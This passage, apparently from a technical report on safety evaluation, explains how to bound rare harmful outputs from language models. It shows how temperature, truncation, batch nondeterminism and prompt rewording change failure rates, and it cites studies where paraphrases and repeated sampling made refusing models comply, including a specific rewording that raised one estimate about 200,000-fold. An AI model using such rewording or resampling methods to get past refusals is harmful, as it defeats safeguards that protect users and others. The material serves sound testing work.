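*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that covers every answer a model has not yet produced, even if nobody listed the possible answers beforehand. After t outputs, the bound is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u is at most the permitted error. Dividing by u makes the requirement stricter for rare answers, since there may be many of them. With a permitted error of 5%, no single unseen answer has a probability above 0.29% after 3,000 outputs. For one answer chosen in advance, the bound would be 0.1%. The 0.29% applies to each answer separately, so many unseen answers could together be much more likely.

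### A system that stays the same

A bound applies to the system that produced the trials. For a language model, the system includes the weights, the decoding settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools the model can use and any filters on its inputs or outputs. Changing any of these can raise or lower the failure probability. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after every change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.

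Suppose a tester keeps counting after the model is updated, and only 1,000 of 30,000 failure-free trials used the current version. The other 29,000 can't be relied on to bound the current version's failure rate, so the bound must come from the 1,000 alone, which gives 0.3%. A provider may also update a hosted model during a test without telling the tester, who would then not know which trials to discard.

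A system's behavior can depend on its surroundings even when its developers believe it doesn't. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A language model that searches the web likewise depends on pages that other people can change at any time.

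For some changes to a system, a simple argument is enough to keep the old bound. Suppose a developer adds a filter that can only replace an output with a fixed refusal. For any given prompt, the filter cannot make a harmful output more likely, so the old bound on harmful outputs still holds. The filter may cause the system to refuse reasonable requests, so the count of trials for that kind of failure has to start again. Removing the filter later would restart the count for harmful outputs as well.

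Other changes affect only some requests. Suppose a model passed 30,000 trials, which puts its failure probability below 0.01% with 95% confidence, and the developer then replaces a tool that it uses for 0.5% of requests. If the developer can show that the system handles all other requests exactly as before, only the affected ones need new tests. If 3,000 trials on those produce no failures, their failure probability is below 0.1%, again with 95% confidence. This adds at most 0.1% × 0.5%, or 0.0005%, to the overall bound, which becomes 0.0105%. The confidence level of the new bound is at least 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong.

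New weights or a new system prompt can affect every request, so this argument does not apply. The developer has to repeat the whole test or justify some prior confidence in the new version.

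## How do decoding settings change the failure probability?

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and its *decoding settings* are the rules that turn these scores into text. Changing these settings doesn't require retraining the model, but it can make a failure thousands of times more or less likely.

### Temperature

The best-known setting is the *temperature*, T. If token i has the score z_i, the program draws it with probability

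exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At temperature T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

The effect is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible tokens, one that leads to a failure and one that doesn't. The odds of failure are then exp((z_fail − z_safe)/T), which equals the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. The table uses odds of 1 to 10,000 at T = 1, which corresponds to a score difference of about 9.2.

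| Temperature | Failure probability | Clean trials needed to exclude it at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 0.7 | 1.9 in a million | 1.6 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 1,400 |

Testing at a lower temperature than the product uses can therefore greatly understate the failure probability. Suppose 30,000 trials at temperature 0.7 produce no failures, which bounds the failure probability at 0.01%. In the two-token case, a model that fails 0.01% of the time at 0.7 fails 0.16% of the time at 1.0, or 16 times as often.

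This conversion works only if the failure depends on a single draw. A failure that takes four draws in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10 at T = 1, also has a total probability of 1 in 10,000 at that temperature. If each draw is a choice between two tokens, the total becomes about 1 in 45 million at T = 0.5 and 1.2 in 1,000 at T = 1.5, which are smaller changes than in the table. Testers rarely know how a failure they have never seen would arise, so they have to test at the temperature the product uses.

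### Why a lower temperature is not always safer

If the failure is the most likely output, lowering the temperature raises its probability. With two possible tokens and a failure probability of 60% at T = 1, the probability rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2.

Lowering the temperature can make a failure more likely even when the safe outputs are more likely in total. Suppose a model has 98 ways to begin a refusal, each with a probability of 1%, and one way to begin a harmful answer, with a probability of 2%. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and sampling at 0.2 raises this to 25%. Greedy decoding gives the harmful answer every time because its opening is more likely than any single refusal opening.

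The best temperature for a product then depends on its mix of prompts. In the constructed example below, the failing token is the more likely of two on 1% of prompts and has odds of 1 to 10,000 on the rest.

| Temperature | Failure probability, 1% of prompts | Failure probability, other 99% | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1 in 100 million | 0.69% |
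| 0.7 | 64% | 1.9 in a million | 0.64% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.61% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 2.2 in 1,000 | 0.78% |

Of these settings, 1.0 has the lowest average, and greedy decoding has the highest even though it removes the rare failures completely.

In experiments, the failure probability doesn't always rise with temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. The models complied least often at 1.0, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that outputs at that temperature may have been too incoherent to be useful.

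A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The program draws an unsuitable token in about one step in 100,000 at a temperature of 0.7, one in 100 at 1.0, and two in three at 1.5. Harmful instructions are less useful when garbled, but garbled text could easily contain a wrong drug dose. A higher temperature may therefore reduce one kind of failure while increasing another, so each kind needs its own bound.

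### Truncation

Developers often remove the unlikely tokens altogether. *Top-k* truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. *Top-p* truncation keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.95. In both cases, the program rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Truncation can make a failure impossible. In the two-token case with odds of 1 to 10,000, the safe token's probability alone exceeds the 0.95 limit, so the program never draws the other token. Sampled trials alone could not prove this, because the upper bound they give on the failure probability never reaches zero.

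A small change in the prompt can remove the protection that top-p sampling gives. If the safe token has a probability of 96%, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token and reduces the failure probability from 4% to zero. If the change lowers the safe token's probability to 94%, which is below the 0.95 threshold, top-p keeps the failing token too, and the failure probability rises to 6%.

Temperature also affects truncation, because programs usually apply it first. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 turns the 4% into 10.7%, so a failure that was impossible becomes fairly common. This can't happen with top-k, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

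Rare tokens can also survive truncation. Nazeri and colleagues found one that was always among the ten most likely tokens despite its low probability. After sampling it, the model wrote content that their judge classified as harmful. Truncation can make such outputs more likely, because rescaling raises the probability of every token that remains.

### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

With greedy decoding, each prompt's failure probability is in principle 0 or 1, so the average failure probability is the share of prompts that fail. Repeating a prompt therefore adds no information, and the tester has to count prompts rather than outputs.

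Finding no failures with greedy decoding doesn't bound the failure probability of the same model when it samples. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful output for one request (0.3%). With 10,000 outputs per request sampled at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful output for 17.9% of requests. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the share rose from 16.6% to 99.5%.

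These numbers don't show that a single sampled answer is more likely to be harmful than a greedy one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% with greedy decoding to 74.0% with sampling. If each request in that 74.0% produced a harmful output once in 10,000 tries, a single sampled answer would be harmful less than 0.01% of the time on average, compared with 1.6% for a greedy answer. The higher figure matters when a user can repeat a request, or when many users make the same one.

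The number of outputs sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. With few outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than about 1,000, it responded harmfully to more requests. A model with a small chance of harmful output on many requests can look safer than one with a large chance on a few, until the tester samples enough outputs to detect the small risks.

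The result also depends on the judge, a small language model that scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Angell and colleagues counted outputs that scored 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that scored exactly 0.75 began with a legal warning and then listed general steps. Another judge might have scored it below 0.75.

The judge's false-alarm rate is probably lower than one in 10,000 outputs, which would be enough by itself to flag 63% of requests. If all of Olmo-3-7B's flags were false, and false alarms were equally common on all requests, the judge would have erred about once in 51,000 outputs. To explain all of the 74.0% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B, it would have to err once in 7,400 outputs, nearly seven times as often.

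That makes it less likely that false alarms explain most of the Llama result, but it doesn't rule it out, because a judge can be less reliable on one model's outputs than on another's. When Larsen had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label identical responses more than once, the labels differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. People could settle the question by reading the flagged outputs.

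The paper gives the temperature but no truncation setting for the tested models. Top-p truncation at 0.95 could have removed many of the rarest failures, so anyone comparing another model with these results needs to know whether it was used.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Programs make their random draws with a *pseudo-random number generator*, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the *seed*. With the same seed, settings and arithmetic, the program repeats its output. Three hundred outputs to one prompt with one seed therefore count as one trial.

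Larsen used five seeds at each temperature and labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed with the seed for 19.4% of requests, averaged over the four models. Llama 3.1 8B was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, where 89% of prompts had fewer than 16 of their 20 responses under the same label, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

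Larsen recommends at least three outputs per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for deployment decisions. These sample sizes are meant for finding the label a model gives most often, and are far too small for bounding rare failures. If a model usually refuses a prompt but complies once in 1,000 times, three outputs will nearly always all be refusals. Three outputs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the per-prompt failure probability, and ten give 26%.

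The same limit affects Larsen's estimate of how many times an attacker would need to repeat a request before it succeeds. Where a model complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two. But a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would usually have no successes in the 20 responses sampled per prompt, so the estimate mostly describes requests that often succeed.

### Proving that a failure is possible

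Nazeri and colleagues looked for a *lower* bound on the per-prompt failure probability that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. They tre all possible outputs as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

The method relies on defining harm so that a harmful output stays harmful whatever follows. Once the judge flags a partial output, the program can therefore add the probability of the whole branch to its total without exploring it further. If it finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00003, the failure probability is at least 0.00005, since unexplored branches can only add to the total.

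The program

1. compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example answers, to find a direction that marks harmful ones;
2. scores each partial output by how well it matches this direction and how probable it is;
3. extends the one with the highest score by its 10 or 20 likeliest tokens;
4. adds the probability of any branch that the judge flags, and repeats from step 2 until half the budget is gone;
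5. spends the other half following promising branches, always taking the likeliest next token.

The activations only guide the search. If they point the wrong way, the program finds fewer failures, but the lower bound remains valid.

The next table shows the results for one harmful request to Llama-3.2-3B with top-k set to 10. The upper bound is the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary sampling, which found no failures. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the upper bound.

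| Temperature | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from sampling | Outputs sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10^-19 | 3.8% | About 95 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 4.2% | About 86 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10^-8 | 4.7% | About 77 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10^-7 | 4.9% | About 73 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10^-7 | 5.2% | About 69 |

The lower bound rises by a factor of more than a trillion between temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, while the upper bound rises only slightly. The slight rise is due to longer outputs at higher temperatures, fewer of which fitted into 1,000 tokens, and isn't a sign of more failures.

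The lower bound of 6.0 × 10^-7 means that the model would give a harmful output at least once in 1.7 million tries on average. Ordinary sampling would need roughly that many outputs to reveal this. The bound also rules out a failure probability below one in 10 million for this prompt and these settings.

However, the proven lower bounds can be far below the observed failure rate, so they are not estimates of it. For another request, to Llama-3.1-8B with top-k at 20 and a temperature of 1.0, about 10% of the sampled outputs were failures, and the 95% interval started at 2.7%. The observed rate was about 180 trillion times the proven lower bound of 5.7 × 10^-16.

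Changes in the lower bound may also reflect how well the search went. When Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the request from the table at temperature 1.0, the bound was 1.3 × 10^-17 with top-k at 10 and 2.2 × 10^-7 with top-k at 20. The wider choice of tokens probably let the program find a harmful output that was much more likely. The slight fall in the bound from temperature 0.8 to 1.0 in the table above therefore doesn't show that the model is safer at 1.0.

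In most of these experiments, the judge was a list of banned words. A word list fits the definition of harm exactly, because later text can't remove a word that has already appeared. It is also crude, since the list for one question about robbery included "fire" and "tunnel", which could appear in a harmless answer.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, which programs treat as greedy decoding, often doesn't make outputs identical, although many testers who use it expect that. In Larsen's experiment, all five responses at temperature zero were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Across all four models, the judge's label changed for 7.8% of prompts. Some of those changes came from the judge itself, which labeled identical responses differently on at least 9 of the 81 prompts where Qwen 2.5's label changed.

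The rest probably comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the programs doing the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the order can change this way without any random number generator.

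Tiny numerical differences can change which token greedy decoding chooses when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the top two tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token in the second run, and everything after it could differ. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

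This variation can turn a refusal into compliance, though rarely. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the responses of three small models at different batch sizes. An automatic judge reported many changed labels, but a manual review by one person confirmed only 17 of 63 candidates, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 suspected cases, 22 labels changed with standard software and none changed with software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch size.

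Even 0.16% is large compared with the bounds a long test can give. If a tester sends 30,000 random prompts one at a time at temperature zero and sees no failures, the bound is 0.01%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, Kadadekar found that about a third of the changes were from refusal to compliance. If 0.16% of labels change on the busy server and a third of those changes produce failures, the failure probability there is about 0.05%, five times the bound. Kadadekar's prompts came from benchmarks, many of them designed to test refusals, so ordinary requests might change less often.

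The tester can avoid the problem by running each trial on the real system at a randomly chosen time. The server's load then varies as it does for users, so the bound includes its effect. Kadadekar similarly recommends testing refusals on the same software and batch settings as the product.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so small rounding differences have more chances to change a token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change it. Rounding would then change 1% of 100-token answers and 59% of 9,000-token chains.

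Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy under greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation across the 12 combinations was 9.15 percentage points for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and 1.71 points for an ordinary model of similar size. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation for both models. The study did not measure harmful outputs, so the size of the effect on safety failures is still unknown.

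They also note that users often can't choose the hardware. Some providers of reasoning models don't let users set the temperature or truncation either. A tester can still use the rule of three to compute an upper bound for such a model without knowing the settings, as long as the provider doesn't change them. The tester may be unable to check whether the provider has changed them.

If the provider of a model like this doesn't reveal the token probabilities, the tester can't use the tree search and can only count failures. Each trial should then include both the chain of thought and the answer, since the program samples both.

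### What a report has to state

A bound is useful only to readers who can tell whether their own system matches the one tested. Larsen's list of experimental details is worth copying. It includes the software versions, processor, batch size, seeds, output limit, and the fact that one judge ran at its provider's default temperature. The next table is a hypothetical example for a test of 30,000 clean trials.

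| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with its system prompt and filters | Any change can alter the failure probability |
| Prompts | 30,000 drawn at random from real use, one output each | Repeated outputs to one prompt may count for little |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Rare failures may be far more common at 1.0 |
| Truncation | Top-p at 0.95, no top-k | A failure that is impossible here may occur without it |
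| Output limit | 512 tokens | The test misses failures that begin later |
| Seeds | A new one for each output | The same seed can repeat the same output |
| Serving | Software version, processor, number format, live batches | Rounding can change an output even at temperature zero |
| Judge | Model, instructions, threshold and temperature | It determines what counts as a failure |

Readers who use different decoding settings can sometimes adjust the bound instead of repeating the test. Suppose the test used no truncation, and the product uses the same temperature but adds top-p sampling at 0.95. Rescaling the remaining probabilities raises each token's probability by at most a factor of 1/0.95, so a 20-token output becomes at most 2.8 times as likely. A bound of 0.01% then becomes 0.028%. For 500 tokens, the factor could exceed 100 billion, which makes the adjustment useless.

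Many developers let customers choose the decoding settings. If a developer offers five temperatures, a tester could run 30,000 trials at each. For all five bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each needs 99% confidence, which raises each bound from 0.01% to 0.015% if no trial fails. A smaller test would draw the temperature at random for each trial, as often as customers choose it, and 30,000 trials without a failure would then bound the overall failure probability at 0.01%. But if only 1% of requests use the highest temperature, that bound would still allow a failure probability of 1% at that temperature.

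## How does rewording the input change the failure probability?

Developers control the decoding settings but not the wording of users' prompts. In one experiment, a slight rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful output from about one in a million to 19%. Sampling one wording thousands of times can therefore give a very low bound that does not hold for other wordings of the same request.

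### Two levels of chance

When someone uses a model, both the user's wording and the model's sampled output vary by chance. Repeated trials of one wording vary only the output, so they bound the failure probability for that wording but not the average over all the wordings people use.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured the two levels separately. They took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared five versions of each: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent every version to five models at temperature zero and had another model judge the answers.

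GPT-4o-mini answered 9.2% of the requests safely in the original wording but unsafely in at least one other version, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 6.2%. Sending the original wording to these two models five times revealed no new unsafe answers, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated outputs differed in text.

Repeats at a higher temperature would probably have found more, because the judge's labels in Larsen's experiment changed more often at temperature 1.0 than at 0.

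Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behavior. It does underestimate the chance that at least one of the five versions gets an unsafe answer, but it doesn't always underestimate the average across versions. The third column below is calculated from their results for each version.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Average of the five versions | At least one of the five |
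|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

For three of the five models, the original wording gave more unsafe answers than the average version. The last column matters when a user keeps rephrasing until the model complies. To predict how many single requests will fail, a tester needs the average across versions, weighted by how often people use each one.

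Some of the lower averages may come from rewordings that made the request milder. According to the judge, only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewordings. But changed intent explains little of the last column. When Zhou and colleagues counted only rewordings that kept the intent, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

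### From one in a million to one in five

Angell and colleagues studied much smaller probabilities. They had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without asking it to make them more effective, which gave 7,725 new prompts. Sampling each prompt 10,000 times would have taken 77 million outputs per model, so they used importance sampling. This method draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often and reweights them to estimate the original model's failure probability.

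The estimates for different wordings of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and the other about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.14% |
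| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 45% |

Phi-4's estimated failure probability on the second request rose by a factor of about 200,000 when the wording changed from asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes to asking how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

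These comparisons exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording because each sets one original against the worst of 25 rewrites. Even if the original were no safer than the rewrites on average, the worst rewrite would have a higher failure probability than the original 25 times out of 26. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also favors those that are too high by chance.

A second check removes the problem of chance errors. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 outputs directly from the unaltered model for the original wording and another 100 for the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst rewrites really were more dangerous, but this check did not measure the effect of an average rewrite.

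The very small values are harder to confirm. At a failure probability of 9.3 × 10^-7, 10,000 direct outputs would have less than a 1% chance of including a failure. If none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.03%. The rewrite's 19% failure probability is more than 600 times higher than that bound, so direct sampling could show a large effect but could not confirm a factor of 200,000. The estimate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B means only that the altered model produced no harmful outputs in the sample.

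Qwen2.5-7B's result for the second request is easier to trust because a probability of 2 in 10,000 is high enough to check by direct sampling. The worst rewrite was about 2,000 times more likely to fail.

Some of the rewrites also changed the request. In one original, the user wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund through a credit card dispute, but the rewrite left out the trick and asked for help to "proceed legally". In another, a plan to beat up a neighbor became a plan to "physically confront" him. A model may reasonably answer the milder version more often. This explanation is less convincing for the request about xenophobia, where the rewrite means almost the same thing, though it could sound a little more like a question about how such beliefs spread.

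### How a safe wording hides a dangerous one

A constructed example shows what such differences do to a bound. Suppose people phrase a request in 25 equally common ways. The model fails once in a million outputs with 24 of them, and 19% of the time with the last. The average failure probability for the request is

(24 × 0.000001 + 0.19) / 25 = 0.76%.

A tester who picks one wording at random has a 96% chance of picking a safe one. If the tester then samples that wording 30,000 times, there is a 97% chance of seeing no failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the failure probability. The bound is correct for that wording, but the failure probability across the wordings people use is 76 times the bound.

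If the tester instead picks a new wording at random for every trial, 393 trials are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. 30,000 trials would produce about 228 failures.

The average failure probability depends heavily on how common the bad wording is. If only one user in 1,000 chose it, the average would be 0.019%, about twice the tester's bound. Angell and colleagues' results don't show how common such wordings are, because Grok-3 wrote the paraphrases and nobody measured how often people use each one.

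A bad wording matters more if users rephrase after a refusal. Someone who tries each of the 25 wordings once has a 19% chance of getting at least one failure, compared with 0.0025% for someone who tries one of the safe wordings 25 times.

### How sensitive are recent models?

Most research on wording measures accuracy on benchmarks rather than rare failures. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It recommended reporting a range of results across plausible formats instead of a single score. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that needs fewer evaluations because it tests only some combinations of question and prompt template and estimates the rest. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions,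 it could estimate the spread in accuracy across 100 templates with as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full.

Some of the sensitivity to rewording reported in early studies came from how answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only about half a point when a language model judged the written answers. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) also found that formatting changes, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on performance.

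But the average can stay stable while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, and these differences could cancel out in the average. So a tester can't rely on a stable benchmark score to determine whether a particular request is safe.

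Newer models are still sensitive to messy input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how far accuracy fell, averaged over the benchmarks, under the most damaging input change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words or altered spacing | 9.3 points | 6.5 points |
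| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrases | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Paraphrase | 5.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss across three kinds of word-level change from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

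Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in scores comes from wording. On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of it to wording, while Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes only 2.7%.

The two figures measure different things. Messing compared four wordings of the instructions, with accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and calculated how much the differences between wordings added to the uncertainty of the average score. Romanou and colleagues used harsher changes, such as typos, and counted every question whose result changed, even when the changes cancelled out in the average. They also ran each version only once, so their figure includes some sampling variation, as they acknowledge.

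Neither figure is very informative about rare failures. Suppose a new wording raises the failure probability from one in a million to one in 1,000. A benchmark with 370 questions and one output per question would still show no failures 69% of the time, even if every question used the new wording. A change of one percentage point is small for a model that is right 85% of the time, but it is 100 times the limit for a model that must fail less than once in 10,000 uses.

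### More prompts or more outputs?

A tester who can afford a fixed number of outputs has to divide them among prompts. Suppose the tester draws m prompts at random from real use and samples k outputs for each. The variance of the estimated average failure probability (the square of its standard error) is

between/m + within/(mk).

*Between* is the variance of the per-prompt failure probability q(x) across prompts. *Within* is the average of q(x) × (1 − q(x)), the variance due to sampling outputs. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding outputs per prompt reduces only the second.

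If the total number of outputs is fixed at T = mk, the variance becomes

(k × between + within) / T.

This is smallest when k is 1, so if new prompts cost nothing, the best plan is to sample one output from each new prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule as part of a method for comparing models.

The next table applies the formula to 30,000 outputs, assuming that 1 in 25 prompts in real use fails 19% of the time and the rest fail once in a million. The average failure probability is again 0.76%, *between* is 0.00139, and *within* is 0.00616.

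| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error of the average | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.05 points | Practically zero |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.08 points | Practically zero |
| 100 | 300 | 0.38 points | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 65% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3.7 points | 93% |

Messing's results on MMLU show the same waste. The typical error from asking each question three times in the same wording was 1.6 to 2.4 times the error from using the same budget on new questions first, and then on new wordings once the questions had run out.

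Repeating prompts makes more sense when new ones take a lot of work or computing. A person may have to remove private details from real prompts, and each new prompt also takes some computing to process. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that the program has to process a prompt's text only once, and can then reuse the stored result for further outputs.

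Let C be the cost of a prompt and c the cost of generating and judging one output. A budget B then pays for B/(C + kc) prompts. Putting this number into the variance formula and minimizing over k gives

k = √((C/c) × (within/between)).

In the example, *within* is 4.44 times *between*. If a prompt costs $1 and an output costs 1 cent, the best k is √(100 × 4.44), or about 21. The next table shows what $1,000 would buy.

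| Outputs per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 0.28 points |
| 21 | 826 | 0.14 points |
| 300 | 250 | 0.24 points |

Sampling 21 outputs per prompt instead of one halves the standard error and only slightly weakens the bound when no failures are observed. In that case, a cautious tester who doesn't know how often bad prompts fail counts only the prompts as trials, not the outputs, as with any clustered trials. The 95% bound would be 0.36% with 826 prompts and 0.30% with 990.

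The best k is larger if bad prompts fail less often. If only a few prompts are bad and each fails with a small probability q, the best k is roughly √(C/(c × q)). With the same costs and a q of 1%, the best k would be about 100.

A tester rarely knows q in advance. A small pilot test can estimate *between* and *within*, but if the pilot has no failures, both estimates are zero and the formula gives no answer. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that dividing the budget based on a small pilot can do worse than dividing it equally.

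Better methods exist for more common outcomes. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, it gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The method was tested on programming scores and may not work as well for failures that occur once in 10,000 uses.

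Some questions require sampling the same prompt more than once, whatever the prompts cost. If a product always sends the same prompt, its developer needs that prompt's failure probability. To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, a tester needs at least two outputs for some of the prompts.

Sampling each prompt more than once also matters if users can ask for another answer. Suppose one model fails 0.01% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Both have the same average failure probability, so a test with one output per prompt can't distinguish them. But a user who asks for ten answers to one prompt has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure from the first model and only a 0.01% chance from the second.

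### Where to find realistic wordings

Fresh prompts help only if they resemble the ones people send. The best source is a random sample of real conversations, like those OpenAI replayed to its new models, because the tester doesn't have to guess which wordings are common.

Most outside testers can't get such a sample. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Say It Another Way* that privacy limits access to data on how people write prompts. Public collections such as WildChat help with common requests, but may contain few examples of a rare one. Testers therefore often ask a language model to write paraphrases.

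Paraphrases written by a language model tend to be tidier than real users' wording. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's paraphrases barely reduced most models' accuracy and sometimes improved it. They suggest that the rewriting may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. Real users also make typos, which reduced accuracy far more in the same tests.

Instructions to the rewriting model can help. Chataigner and colleagues wrote rules for five kinds of change, including synonyms, a more formal style and African American English. They then checked whether each paraphrase followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

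The researchers built automatic filters from human judgments of 4,452 of the paraphrases. Among the paraphrases that the filters accepted, 93% of those written in a formal style were good, but only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice were. Anyone using such filters for a safety test would still have to read a sample of the accepted paraphrases.

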